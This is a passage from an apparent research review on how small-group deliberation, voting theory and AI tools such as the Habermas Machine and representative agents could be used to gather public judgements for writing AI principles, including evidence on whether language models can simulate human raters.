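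Replacing the formula with language models hasn't solved the problem so far. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave AI agents the survey records of real people from a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea, which asked whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who took a side, 57% wanted to resume construction at the start and 59% at the end. Across four sets of agents, that share ranged from 29% to 70% at the start and from 31% to 49% after three rounds of debate in groups of six. Debate didn't consistently bring the agents closer to the real panel than having them speak without hearing each other.

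### When people talk only to their own side

Experiments with people better test how like-minded and mixed groups differ. Like-minded groups are reputed to polarise because their members hear a one-sided set of arguments and may want to fit in.

In *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013) tested this in Finland, using immigration as the topic. They sent 14 questions to 12,000 randomly chosen adults in the Turku region and scored the answers from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They left out people near the middle and divided the rest into a restrictive and a permissive side. In the spring of 2012, 207 people came for a day. They randomly assigned people from each side to like-minded groups or to mixed groups with four people from each side. Nearly all the groups had eight members.

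Everyone heard the same short factual briefing and then talked for about four hours, including lunch. A trained moderator in each group read out rules about respecting others and giving reasons, and stepped in if someone dominated or withdrew.

| Participants | Type of group | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | Mixed | 1.8 points more permissive |
| Restrictive | Like-minded | 0.67 points more permissive |
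| Permissive | Mixed | no significant change |
| Permissive | Like-minded | slightly more permissive |

The restrictive groups moved towards the middle when they talked among themselves, which is the opposite of what the theory of group polarisation predicts. The permissive like-minded groups polarised only slightly. People learned about the same amount in both kinds of group. *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions* (2015), the journal version of the study, reports the same main findings and concludes that the norms of deliberation can offset the harm of talking only to one's own side.

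The design doesn't fully support that conclusion. Every discussion group had a moderator, rules and a briefing, so the experiment can't show that these prevented polarisation. The researchers also selected people who gave fairly strong answers on the first survey, and such people tend to give milder answers the next time even if nothing happens in between. This may account for part of the restrictive side's movement. It should affect mixed and like-minded groups equally, though, so the difference of about 1.1 points between them is more convincing evidence that meeting opponents matters. That difference is fairly uncertain, because the restrictive side had only about 42 people in like-minded groups, at five tables.

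As in the simulation, people changed more when they met the other camp than when they stayed apart. But in the simulation, both sides of an evenly mixed group should move towards each other, whereas in Turku only the restrictive side moved. The simulation also can't explain why five restrictive groups became more permissive without any permissive members. Something other than the members' starting opinions must have moved them, perhaps the facts in the briefing or the norms of the event.

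A developer that recorded only the final judgements from this event would have a sample more permissive than the public, for two reasons. First, 66% of the permissive people whom Grönlund and colleagues invited attended, but only 47% of the restrictive people did, and those who stayed away were more restrictive than those who came. Second, the discussion made the restrictive people who attended more permissive and left most of the others' views unchanged. Only the second could be a legitimate result of learning.

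### Starting apart and then mixing

Like-minded groups can also be protected spaces where people who find political disagreement difficult can take part more easily, as Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund point out in *Talking with like-minded people*. Two of our 20 minority raters might say very little at a table with eight opponents, but with other minority raters they could at least work out what they want and how to argue for it.

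Changing the groups between rounds can achieve both. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes how a citizens' committee in Winterthur, Switzerland, did this when it distributed money for arts projects. The city invited 300 randomly chosen residents, 37 accepted, and 35 attended the final workshop in April 2024. They had already voted online on the 56 shortlisted projects.

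The organisers used those votes to place each person on a two-dimensional map of opinion, with people who voted alike close together. They then divided the map into six wedges with almost equal numbers of people. In the first round, the people in each wedge met as a group, so that supporters of niche projects could make their case without a majority at the table. In the second round, people moved to mixed groups to look for projects with broader appeal. The committee decided to distribute half of the budget by applying MES to the votes and the other half by deliberation. MES funded 18 projects and deliberation funded 17.

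A developer could seat its 100 raters in the same way, using the ballots they cast on arrival. Two of the ten tables would hold most or all of the 20 minority raters in the first round, and each table would have about two of them in the second. Mehra and colleagues didn't simulate this sequence, since their like-minded groups met only once. The Winterthur workshop doesn't show that changing tables helped either, because it had no comparison group that stayed at the same tables.

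*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a later Winterthur study, offers some indirect evidence on fixed groups. People discussed projects twice within their assigned groups, and the researchers examined what predicted each person's final votes. They report odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that a person was more likely to vote for a project when the predictor was higher.

| Predictor of a person's final vote | Odds ratio | Uncertainty range |
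|---|---|---|
| Own online rating before the workshop | 1.69 | 1.54–1.86 |
| Own group's support, round 1 | 1.70 | 1.50–1.92 |
| Own group's support, round 2 | 1.86 | 1.67–2.08 |
| Broad support from other groups | 2.94 | 2.23–3.86 |

The second round with the same people predicted votes about as well as the first, which is some reason to think that more discussion matters even without new participants. Support from other groups, which people heard about when everyone met, was the strongest predictor in the table. Perhaps groups that report to each other can get some of the benefit of reshuffling without swapping members. But these are only correlations, and a project that several groups like may win votes simply because it is good. The predictors may also use different scales, so the sizes of their ratios aren't strictly comparable.

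The same study found that projects with more group support than their online ratings suggested were less likely to gain further individual points, with an odds ratio of 0.38. The researchers describe participants as balancing and reasoning strategically, so people were probably saving their points for projects that still needed them. Mehra's agents never do this, but some raters who know how the other tables voted may stop approving a principle that looks certain to win. Private ballots don't prevent this if the tables have already announced their results.

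A developer could compare fixed and reshuffled groups during its own event. It could keep five of its ten tables together all weekend, reshuffle the people at the other five after each session, and give both halves the same briefing and the same hours of discussion. Ten tables are too few to detect a small difference, so it would have to pool results from several events. Private ballots after every session would also show when people stop changing their minds. If that happens on Saturday evening, the developer can drop the Sunday sessions.

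## How large should the groups be, and how many are needed?

Ten groups of ten is a convenient way to divide 100 raters, but the developer could also form five groups of 20 or 25 groups of four. Mathematical work on voting suggests that groups of three or four are large enough to improve a collective decision. The argument relies on how strongly people feel, which ordinary votes don't record.

### How wrong can a vote go?

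Suppose 100 raters choose between a verdict on immigration and a balanced answer, and one could measure how far each answer is from what each rater wants. The two answers are 10 points apart. Fifty-one raters are about 5 points from each answer but very slightly prefer the verdict. The other 49 want exactly the balanced answer, so they are 0 points from it and 10 from the verdict.

The verdict wins by 51 votes to 49. Its total distance from the raters is 51 × 5 + 49 × 10 = 745, while the balanced answer's is 51 × 5 = 255. The winning answer is therefore 2.9 times as far from the raters as the alternative. A procedure's distortion is the highest value this ratio can take across all the opinions that could lie behind the votes.

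A better voting rule can't fix this. The same votes could come from 51 people who want exactly the verdict and 49 who only slightly prefer the balanced answer. The balanced answer would then be about three times as far from people's views, on average, as the verdict. No deterministic rule that uses only people's rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3. A rule that picks partly at random can hedge between the two possibilities, but no such rule can guarantee a distortion below 2.11.

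Model training has the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when people's preferences differ, anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average reward. But the worst case also assumes that nearly indifferent raters all pick the same side. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), which measures the loss in average utility, assumes that people choose with some randomness, and its bounds are much less pessimistic. If our 51 raters chose almost at random, the balanced answer would win by roughly 74 votes to 26. Deliberation therefore probably has less to correct in real votes than the figure of 3 suggests.

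### Groups of three or four

Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, analyse a procedure with three steps:

1. The organisers draw many small groups at random.
2. Each group discusses two options and picks one.
3. The Copeland rule picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, each decided by a majority of the groups.

They model the discussion in two ways. In the averaging model, a group picks the option with the smaller total distance from its members. One committed supporter of balance can outweigh two nearly indifferent members who prefer the verdict, so a random group of three picks the verdict only if all three members are nearly indifferent. With our 100 raters, that happens about 13% of the time. In the random-choice model, each option's chance of winning is proportional to the total strength of preference for it. If one member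 prefers balance with strength 8 and two prefer the verdict with strength 1 each, the group picks balance 80% of the time.

The table shows the distortion that each group size guarantees.

| Group size | Averaging model | Random-choice model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.41 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| 4 | not calculated | 1.91 |
| Limit for any rule without deliberation | 3 | 2.11 |

Groups of three therefore beat every deterministic voting rule in the averaging model, and groups of four beat every randomised rule in the random-choice model. In both models the guarantee approaches 1, the best possible value, as groups grow, but most of the improvement comes while groups are still small.

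Pairs do badly because they can tie. Suppose about 71 of 100 raters want exactly the balanced answer and the other 29 want exactly the verdict. Every mixed pair is tied, and if all the ties go to the verdict, it wins about half the pairs despite being roughly 2.4 times as far from the raters on average. A third member would break those ties. With groups of three and two options, the winner is at worst about 1.67 times as far from the raters as the other option.

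The guarantees are weaker with more options because the Copeland winner may lose to the best option directly. It must then beat some third option that beats the best one. Each of these two steps can multiply the distance by up to 1.67, and 1.67 squared gives the 2.78 in the table. The general formula is

$$\text{distortion} \le \left(\frac{1+\theta}{1-\theta}\right)^2$$

Here θ is the strongest average preference an option can have and still lose at least half the group discussions. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is about 0.25 for groups of three in the averaging model.

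Pairs can do better under the procedure in *Deliberation via Matching* (Munagala, Ye and Zhang, 2025), which matches people who disagree about two options and counts the individual votes as well as the pairs' decisions. This lowers the guarantee to 3, or to 2 when there are only two options. In a large population, each person needs to compare only one pair of options and have one conversation, which is very little work for a rater. However, the best deterministic voting rules also achieve a guarantee of 3 without any discussion.

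### Why groups need a short agenda

These results hold only if groups compare particular options. If each group instead names its favourite from an unlimited list, no fixed group size can bring the guarantee below 3.

Goel and colleagues explain this with an extreme example. Suppose there are 100 raters, and every possible group of three has an answer tailored to it, at distance 1 from its members and distance 3 from everyone else. A common answer is at distance just over 1 from all the raters. Each group names its own tailored answer, so the common answer never appears in the votes and no voting rule can select it. Whichever tailored answer wins, its average distance is (3 × 1 + 97 × 3)/100 = 2.94, nearly three times that of the common answer. But if the organisers ask groups to compare the common answer with a tailored one, almost every group prefers the common one.

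Asking each table for its best principle and then voting on the nominations is therefore risky. It is safer to collect the drafts first and have the groups compare or rank them. Fifty drafts make 1,225 possible pairs, far too many to compare in one weekend, but in the averaging model a group can rank all the drafts at once.

The guarantees also assume an unlimited number of groups. Our 100 raters make only 33 groups of three, so the share of groups preferring one option has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. People could join several groups to reduce this error, but some would remain because we sampled only 100 people.

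### Do groups weigh strength of feeling correctly?

The proofs assume that groups weigh each member's preference correctly. Goel and colleagues test a milder version of the random-choice model in which influence grows with the square root of strength, so someone who cares four times as much has only twice the influence. The guarantee for groups of three worsens from 2.31 to 2.98, which is worse than the 2.74 that the best known randomised voting rule achieves without discussion. As groups get larger, the guarantee approaches 2 rather than 1.

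Nobody can directly observe how strong a rater's preferences are. A rater may speak forcefully out of confidence or habit, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out differences in persuasive skill and people's tendency to follow their party. The model also leaves out learning, since members arrive with fixed preferences and only reveal how strong they are.

Even a distortion of 1 would not make the outcome representative in every sense. Distortion measures the total distance to a single winning option, and the option that minimises it may give a minority nothing. To choose a list of principles, the developer would still need a proportional rule such as PAV.

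### Bargaining over new options

Groups can also search for an option nobody has listed. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) proposes a chain of two-person negotiations. Each new pair tries to improve on the previous pair's outcome, which stands if the new pair fails to agree.

Suppose the options run from 0 (the assistant never gives an opinion) to 10 (it always does), and the current draft is at 9. One negotiator wants 2 and the other wants 6. They settle on 6, because both prefer it to the draft. The next pair wants 4 and 10, and any move away from 6 would make one of them worse off, so the draft stays at 6. In each case the outcome is the median of the two negotiators' positions and the draft's.

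When opinions lie on a line, a grid or a similar structure, the expected distortion approaches 1.208. It falls below 1.22 within nine negotiations, which need at most 20 people. A single negotiation can't guarantee a distortion below 1.316, so repeating the process helps. For arbitrary structures, the guarantee is only that distortion won't exceed 3.

Goel and Lee (2016), in *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making*, show that groups of three can do better still. Each group passes its votes to one participant, and new groups keep meeting until one person holds all the votes. If each group picks its middle position, the final choice gets arbitrarily close to the best one as the number of participants grows. They prove that, under some natural conditions, no sequence of two-person meetings can do this, because a pair, unlike a trio, has no majority that can outvote an extreme member.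 They note that opinions in their model never change in response to new information.

### Small groups and factual questions

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment with people on whether debate makes a crowd more accurate. At a live event, 5,180 people individually answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight again individually.

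The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of all 1,400 first answers. This improvement wasn't just the effect of a second attempt, because on the questions that people had not discussed, the crowd's second answers were less than 3% more accurate than its first.

One or two groups did no better than the average of their own members' first answers, and the advantage appeared only with three groups. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so averaging across several groups could cancel some of their errors. Every group had five members, so the experiment can't show whether five is the best size.

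Small groups also won't necessarily give better judgements about answers on immigration. Researchers can check an estimate against the tower's real height, but they have no such check on a group that moves towards the balanced answer. Averaging the groups' judgements is less helpful when the developer needs to know that opinion is split 60–40.

### What happens with moral questions?

In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) studied dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit the greatest number of people. Participants judged whether this was acceptable, first alone, then in groups of four or five, and then alone again. The groups accepted it more readily than their members did alone, either before or after the discussion. According to the study's highlights (reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution, 2021), discussion did not change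 people's private judgements, and they went along with group decisions they didn't necessarily believe in.

Goel and colleagues' model could explain part of the gap if the members who accepted the rule-breaking felt more strongly than the others. But Keshmirian and colleagues attribute it to conformity, and found that groups were less stressed by the dilemmas than individuals. If they are right, a developer who treated the joint decisions as the members' own views would misreport those views, and adding more groups would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

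The shift may also depend on who takes part. In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, groups of three had to reach unanimous decisions on two such dilemmas over video calls. The age difference in the title is a reason not to assume that discussion has the same effect in every group.

Groups of three can sometimes agree even on polarised issues. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, found that people confident in a moderate opinion were important in bringing the others together. This resembles Goel and Lee's model, in which the middle member of a trio prevails. But agreement is not evidence of a better judgement, and none of these experiments compared several group sizes.

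### The statistical cost of talking

People's judgements become less independent once they have talked to each other. If a group of ten hears a good argument, all ten may shift in the same direction, and counting them as ten separate opinions overstates how much evidence the developer has.

Suppose each group has m members, individual opinions have variance σ², and any two members of the same group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a group's average combines m individual variances with m(m − 1) shared terms:

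$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

Without the correlation, the variance would be σ²/m. The bracket is therefore the factor by which talking inflates it, and n raters carry the information of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters are worth 100/1.9, or about 53. The table applies the same correlation to other group sizes. Its last column gives the margin of error when opinion is evenly divided.

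| Group size | Groups | Equivalent independent raters | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discussion) | 100 | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 2 | 50 | 91 | ±10.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 77 | ±11.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 71 | ±11.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 53 | ±13.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 34 | ±16.7 |

Adding tables helps more than adding people to existing tables. If the developer recruits another 100 raters, seating them at the existing ten tables, now 20 to a table, gives the equivalent of 69 independent raters, while opening ten more tables of ten gives 105. Ten tables can never be equivalent to more than 10/0.1 = 100 independent raters, however large they are.

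Navajas and colleagues saw a similar effect in the answers people gave alone after the discussion. When each person came from a different group, the error was on average 26% smaller than when the same number of people came from whole groups.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true correlation may vary with group size. Members of a small group hear more from each other, so their views could become more alike. Groups of five would need a correlation above 0.225 to lose more information than groups of ten do at 0.1.

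Some correlation within tables is harmless. If each table of ten adopts its members' average rating, the correlation rises to 1, and the formula gives 100 raters an effective sample size of ten. But the overall average is unchanged and as precise as before, because table averages vary much less than individual ratings. Precision falls when something pushes a whole table in one direction, such as a forceful speaker or a moderator's framing. Reshuffling people between rounds spreads those influences across tables, so the final groups are no longer independent and the formula no longer applies.

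### Choosing a size

Statistically, the smallest groups are best, and according to the voting theory, groups of three or four already get most of the benefit. But in very small groups, many people will have nobody to talk to who disagrees with them. If 20 of the 100 raters hold a minority view, about 40% of random groups of four will have no minority member. Even if the raters were assigned deliberately, at least five of the 25 groups would have none, whereas with groups of five, every group could have one.

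Goel and colleagues cite research in which pressure to conform appears at around five people and conversation gets worse above eight. The evidence for a precise cut-off is thin, but groups of five to eight seem reasonable for a contested question. A lone minority member in a group of five may find it hard to speak up, which is a reason to prefer the upper end of that range.

If judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, matching the precision of 100 independent raters takes 140 people in 28 groups of five, about 170 people in 21 groups of eight, or 190 people in 19 groups of ten. Smaller groups require fewer participants but more moderators, so the cheapest design depends on the relative costs of recruitment and moderation.

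## What should be recorded, and can AI run the discussion?

After a weekend in small groups, our 100 raters must produce something a developer can train a model on. They could each record a private judgement, agree on one joint statement, or write a slate, which is a short list of statements that each represent a proportionate share of the raters. Language models can help to write a statement or a slate. Researchers have also used them to prepare people for a discussion and to represent them in it.

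### Private judgements, one statement or several?

Suppose, as before, that 80 raters want the assistant to present each side of a political question without giving an opinion, and 20 want direct answers.

| Record | What it might contain | What it preserves of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Private judgements | 80 votes for balance, 20 for direct answers | Their number and each person's choice |
| One joint statement | "Present the main views, and give a verdict only if the user asks" | Whatever the wording concedes to them, but not their number |
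| Slate of five statements | Four on balance, one on direct answers | One statement and a rough idea of their share |

Private judgements are the safest record because they show how many people dissented and let people disagree with the group's decision. But a survey can leave out the option people want, so it makes sense to have groups draft the text and everyone then rate it privately.

Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues developed a method for writing slates, which they call generative social choice. A simplified version for our raters would have four steps:

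1. Each rater writes an opinion in their own words.
2. A language model drafts many statements and predicts how much each rater would agree with each one.
3. Five statements for 100 people means one for every 20, so a program looks for the statement that some group of 20 would like most, judging each group by its least enthusiastic member.
4. The program sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the rest until it has five statements.

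A united minority of 20 should normally get a statement of its own. A minority of 15 may have to share one with five people from the majority, who could shift it towards their own view. A slate is also harder to train on than a single statement because it can contain contradictory instructions, such as "never give a verdict" and "give a straight answer", and someone has to decide how the model should combine them.

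The method's fairness guarantee holds only if the model predicts people's agreement well. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, doubts that models can do this on contested topics. But his evidence comes from models talking to each other or answering surveys themselves, which is different from predicting how a particular person would rate a statement.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a closer test, in which language models read a person's written opinion and rated a summary of many people's opinions. The models' ratings of how well the summary represented the person had a correlation of at most about 0.35 with the person's own rating. A small model trained for this task reached about 0.48, averaged over several kinds of rating. People's own inconsistency probably explains some of the shortfall, but predictions this weak can't replace a vote.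 A developer that uses a slate should show it to the 100 raters and check the claimed shares against their private ballots.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a joint statement

The best-known system for writing joint statements is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes its forerunner. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. One language model drafted 16 joint statements, and a second, trained on earlier participants' ratings, predicted how much each person would agree with each draft. The group then saw the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

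People preferred these statements to those the same model wrote without the extra training more than 70% of the time. They preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion written by another group member 65% of the time. When a question divided the group, at least one of the system's statements won everyone's agreement in 41% of cases.

To check whether the system was just writing bland statements that anyone would accept, Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting. Those members agreed with the result less than the others did, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected the particular opinions that went into them.

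Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, added a round of criticism. The full procedure took about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion.
2. One model drafts many candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a program counts the predicted rankings like ballots in an election.
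4. The members rank the leading candidates themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement.
5. Each member criticises it in writing. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements and selects among them in the same way.
6. The members rank the revisions, then choose between the winning revision and the first statement.

The experiments' 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups also ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues found that this did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. The simulated election in step 3 contributed more to the statements' popularity than any other part of the system.

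The team also held a "virtual citizens' assembly" with a demographically representative sample of UK residents. It reproduced the main findings, and on some topics the separate groups' views moved in the same direction. The name somewhat overstates what took place, because participants exchanged text with a machine rather than talking to each other.

### Ratings, rankings and minorities

The 2022 system chose statements by predicted ratings and the 2024 system by predicted rankings. People can gain influence by exaggerating their ratings, and one person's 7 may not mean the same as another's. But rankings don't record how strongly people feel, as the work on distortion in the previous section showed. Suppose three members of a group of five want balance and two want a verdict, and they would rate three candidate statements as follows.

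| Statement | The three | The two | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never give a verdict | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Give a verdict only if the user asks | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Always give a verdict | 2 | 7 | 4.0 | 2 |

The compromise has both the highest average and the highest minimum, so it would win whether the rule was to maximise the average or the score of the unhappiest member. This may be why Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two rules. With rankings, "never give a verdict" beats each of the others by three votes to two. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine used to count rankings, always picks an option that beats every other one head to head, so it would choose "never give a verdict" and the two dissenters would get nothing.

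In practice the drafting model uses everyone's opinions, so most candidates are probably less one-sided than these. Tessler and colleagues found that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them. After the round of criticism, the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight, presumably because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it.

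A developer might welcome this as protection for the minority, but then it can't call the text proportionate. With 20 groups of five, every group's statement could have the same tilt, and adding more groups would not remove it.

### What does agreement with a statement mean?

Both systems used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. Later work has focused less on whether a model can write a popular statement than on what that popularity means. Flechtner doesn't dispute the 2024 result but considers it "underdetermined", because high ratings are compatible with two explanations. People may have absorbed each other's reasons and found common ground, or the system may have produced wording that offended nobody.

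One way to offend nobody is to be vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measured vagueness by asking raters whether a text allows particular actions. If x is the share who think that it does, the disagreement score for that case is

$$d = 4x(1-x)$$

A text's ambiguity is the average of this score across many cases. For example, the developer could show our 100 raters the principle "discuss political questions fairly" and an answer that ends with a verdict on immigration. If 90 people think the principle allows the answer, the score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. If 50 do, the score is 1, the maximum, and the principle gives the model almost no guidance about verdicts.

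Dong and colleagues applied this measure to the Habermas Machine's statements on eight topics, using only groups that had begun with members on both sides. Participants were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous statements and more likely to agree slightly or be neutral, while the share who disagreed barely changed. Vagueness therefore seems to have weakened some participants' support without persuading opponents. In four public consultations, ambiguous proposals were also not consistently better at attracting support from both sides.

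These ambiguity scores came from simulated raters, whose ranking of texts correlated at only 0.48 with that of human raters in a test on one topic. The result is encouraging for joint statements, but a developer should repeat the exercise with people before relying on it.

A model has to apply the statement to thousands of answers during training, and Dong and colleagues cite a finding that different systems applying the same constitution reached the same judgement only 73% of the time. Having the raters use the statement to judge a few dozen cases would show where the wording fails and privately record what each person thought they had agreed to. The same check would work for a rubric written by members of the public.

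### Whose views do AI summaries leave out?

The Habermas Machine worked with small groups, but a developer may want to condense hundreds of opinions at once. Language models can do this in seconds, though *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that their summaries represented minority views less well.

They asked 3,000 Americans for written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, then judged a summary of other people's opinions. They call the combined dataset DeliberationBank. They used the human judgements to train the small scoring model mentioned earlier, which then graded summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. The summaries improved as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100.

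To study minority views, the team collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. On tariffs, scores for how well the summaries represented people were up to 0.08 lower for those who said yes than for everyone else. On how AI had changed their lives, the gap was about 0.02. The tariff gap is substantial, given that the average overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07.

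The team also used software to pick out the most unusual opinions among people with the same stance or topic. These opinions scored about 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers divided people at random into groups of the same sizes, so the difference in group size did not explain it.

Neither definition matches our 20 raters very well. Some people who thought they were in the minority held common views and expressed them hesitantly, while the software found people with unusual reasons, whatever their position. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%. All the gaps also depend on the scoring model, whose scores agreed only moderately with people's. Still, a developer that trains on a summary should ask the people summarised whether it includes their views, and report the minority's answers separately.

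### AI that prepares people for a discussion

AI can also help before a discussion begins, without writing any text the developer will use. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a short briefing on a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Each group of three then discussed the policy by text chat.

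Discussions held after participants used the chatbot scored higher on a standard index of discussion quality, which measures how well people give reasons, respect counterarguments and look for agreement. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median control group. Reflecting alone made no detectable difference. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start, which is another reason to group people with those they disagree with.

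However, the developer's data might look much the same with or without the chatbot. From start to finish, people's opinions moved by about 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot, 0.76 after solitary reflection and 0.79 after the video. The average direction of change didn't differ either. With the chatbot, more people reconsidered before the discussion and fewer during it. A better conversation may be valuable in itself, or may help a group write a better joint text, but this experiment is not evidence that it leads to different private judgements.

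The quality scores may also be biased, because the same model, Gemma 4, ran the reflection chats and graded the discussions. It may have given higher grades to arguments it had helped people form. Li and colleagues reduced this concern by comparing its grades with another Google model's and checking a sample of 108 messages by hand. A better test would use human graders who don't know which groups used the chatbot.

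### Agents that speak for people

A more radical option is to let AI hold the discussion. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a study led from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, gave people AI agents that interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. The 746 American participants each tried three ways of dividing a budget between four AI safety priorities:

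- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone.
- **Pluralistic agents:** the person's agent discussed the budget with other agents.
- **Direct discussion:** the person joined the discussion themselves.

Participants' average satisfaction was 6.1 out of 10 with the single AI, 6.9 with the agents and 7.6 with direct discussion. The main finding is that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% appears to come from a standard satisfaction questionnaire, on which the agents scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 higher. The share was 58% when participants compared the three processes directly, and only 40% for ratings they gave during the discussion. The agents did better than the single AI on all these measures,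 but how close they came to direct discussion depended on the measure.

The direct discussion was also a poor substitute for a discussion among human raters, because each participant talked with four AI agents playing invented characters. When asked to compare being represented by an agent with talking to other people, participants were evenly split, but none of them had talked to another person in the study.

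A second experiment examined which agents had more influence on the group's budget. The researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions in 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people. They measured each agent's influence by the total variation distance between the group's budget and the budget its simulated person had wanted, with a smaller distance meaning more influence.

Some people had more influence for reasons unrelated to how many others shared their view. Telling their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative helped, as did stating exact numbers and speaking later. Claude Opus 5 agents also got more of what they asked for than the others, and Mistral Large agents got less.

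If agents like these wrote a constitution, raters who understood the system could gain influence by instructing their agents to talk more and concede less. Many would presumably do so, because participants with less cooperative agents also liked being represented by them more. A developer could reduce this risk by giving every agent the same model and word limit and randomising the speaking order. Letting the agents argue but having the 100 people vote privately on the result would be safer still.

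### Can AI models replace the raters?

The agents in that study were at least each based on an interview with a real person. Some researchers propose simulating the people too, which would let a developer run thousands of deliberations overnight and train on the results. The first problem is that simulated people agree too easily. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people drafted policies, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers therefore switched to having the agents divide a budget, where giving more to one priority means giving less to another.

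Flechtner compared groups of five AI agents with human citizens' assemblies on 12 topics, in 1,980 runs. The agents discussed the topics about as politely and thoroughly as people, according to an automated quality score. But before the discussion, the agents' survey answers were only about a third as far apart as people's (an average distance of 6.5, compared with 18.8). Deliberation brought people's answers closer together but moved the agents' very slightly apart.

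He also measured whether groups came to reason more consistently, using the Deliberative Reason Index. For each pair of members, it compares how similar their views of the relevant considerations are with how similar their policy rankings are:

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - 2 \times \operatorname{mean}_{\text{pairs}}\left|\rho_{\text{considerations}} - \rho_{\text{policies}}\right|$$

Here ρ is the correlation between two members' answers. Two people lower the index if they agree on the considerations but want opposite policies, but not if they disagree about both. The index rose by 0.099 in the human assemblies but by only 0.029 among agents with detailed instructions to deliberate well, and the confidence interval for the agents' increase included zero.

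Some of the missing diversity is due to the design. Most groups were five copies of one model with the same instructions, and Flechtner turned off the randomness in their answers. Groups that mixed models from different companies were more varied, at 9.5, but only half as varied as people. In a pilot with 60 discussions, he gave the agents different values based on real participants' answers. This raised their initial diversity to 27.7, above the human level, but the index still didn't improve. The pilot is small, but it suggests that assigning agents different opinions doesn't make them change those opinions as people do.

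In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested this kind of change using data from America in One Room, the deliberative poll after which Democrats and Republicans disliked each other less. They gave language models the demographic profiles of the 526 participants and had the models answer the survey twice, first without the briefing and then with it. The table shows the average change on five questions about the other party, such as whether its supporters "just don't know enough". The scale runs from 0 to 10, and a negative number means less hostility.

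| Respondents | Change |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, three of the models overstated the human change by five to seven times, and DeepSeek's voters hardly changed. Wali and Tayyab argue that the models rely on stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing. When they replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, GPT-5.1's voters became less hostile (a change of −0.75).

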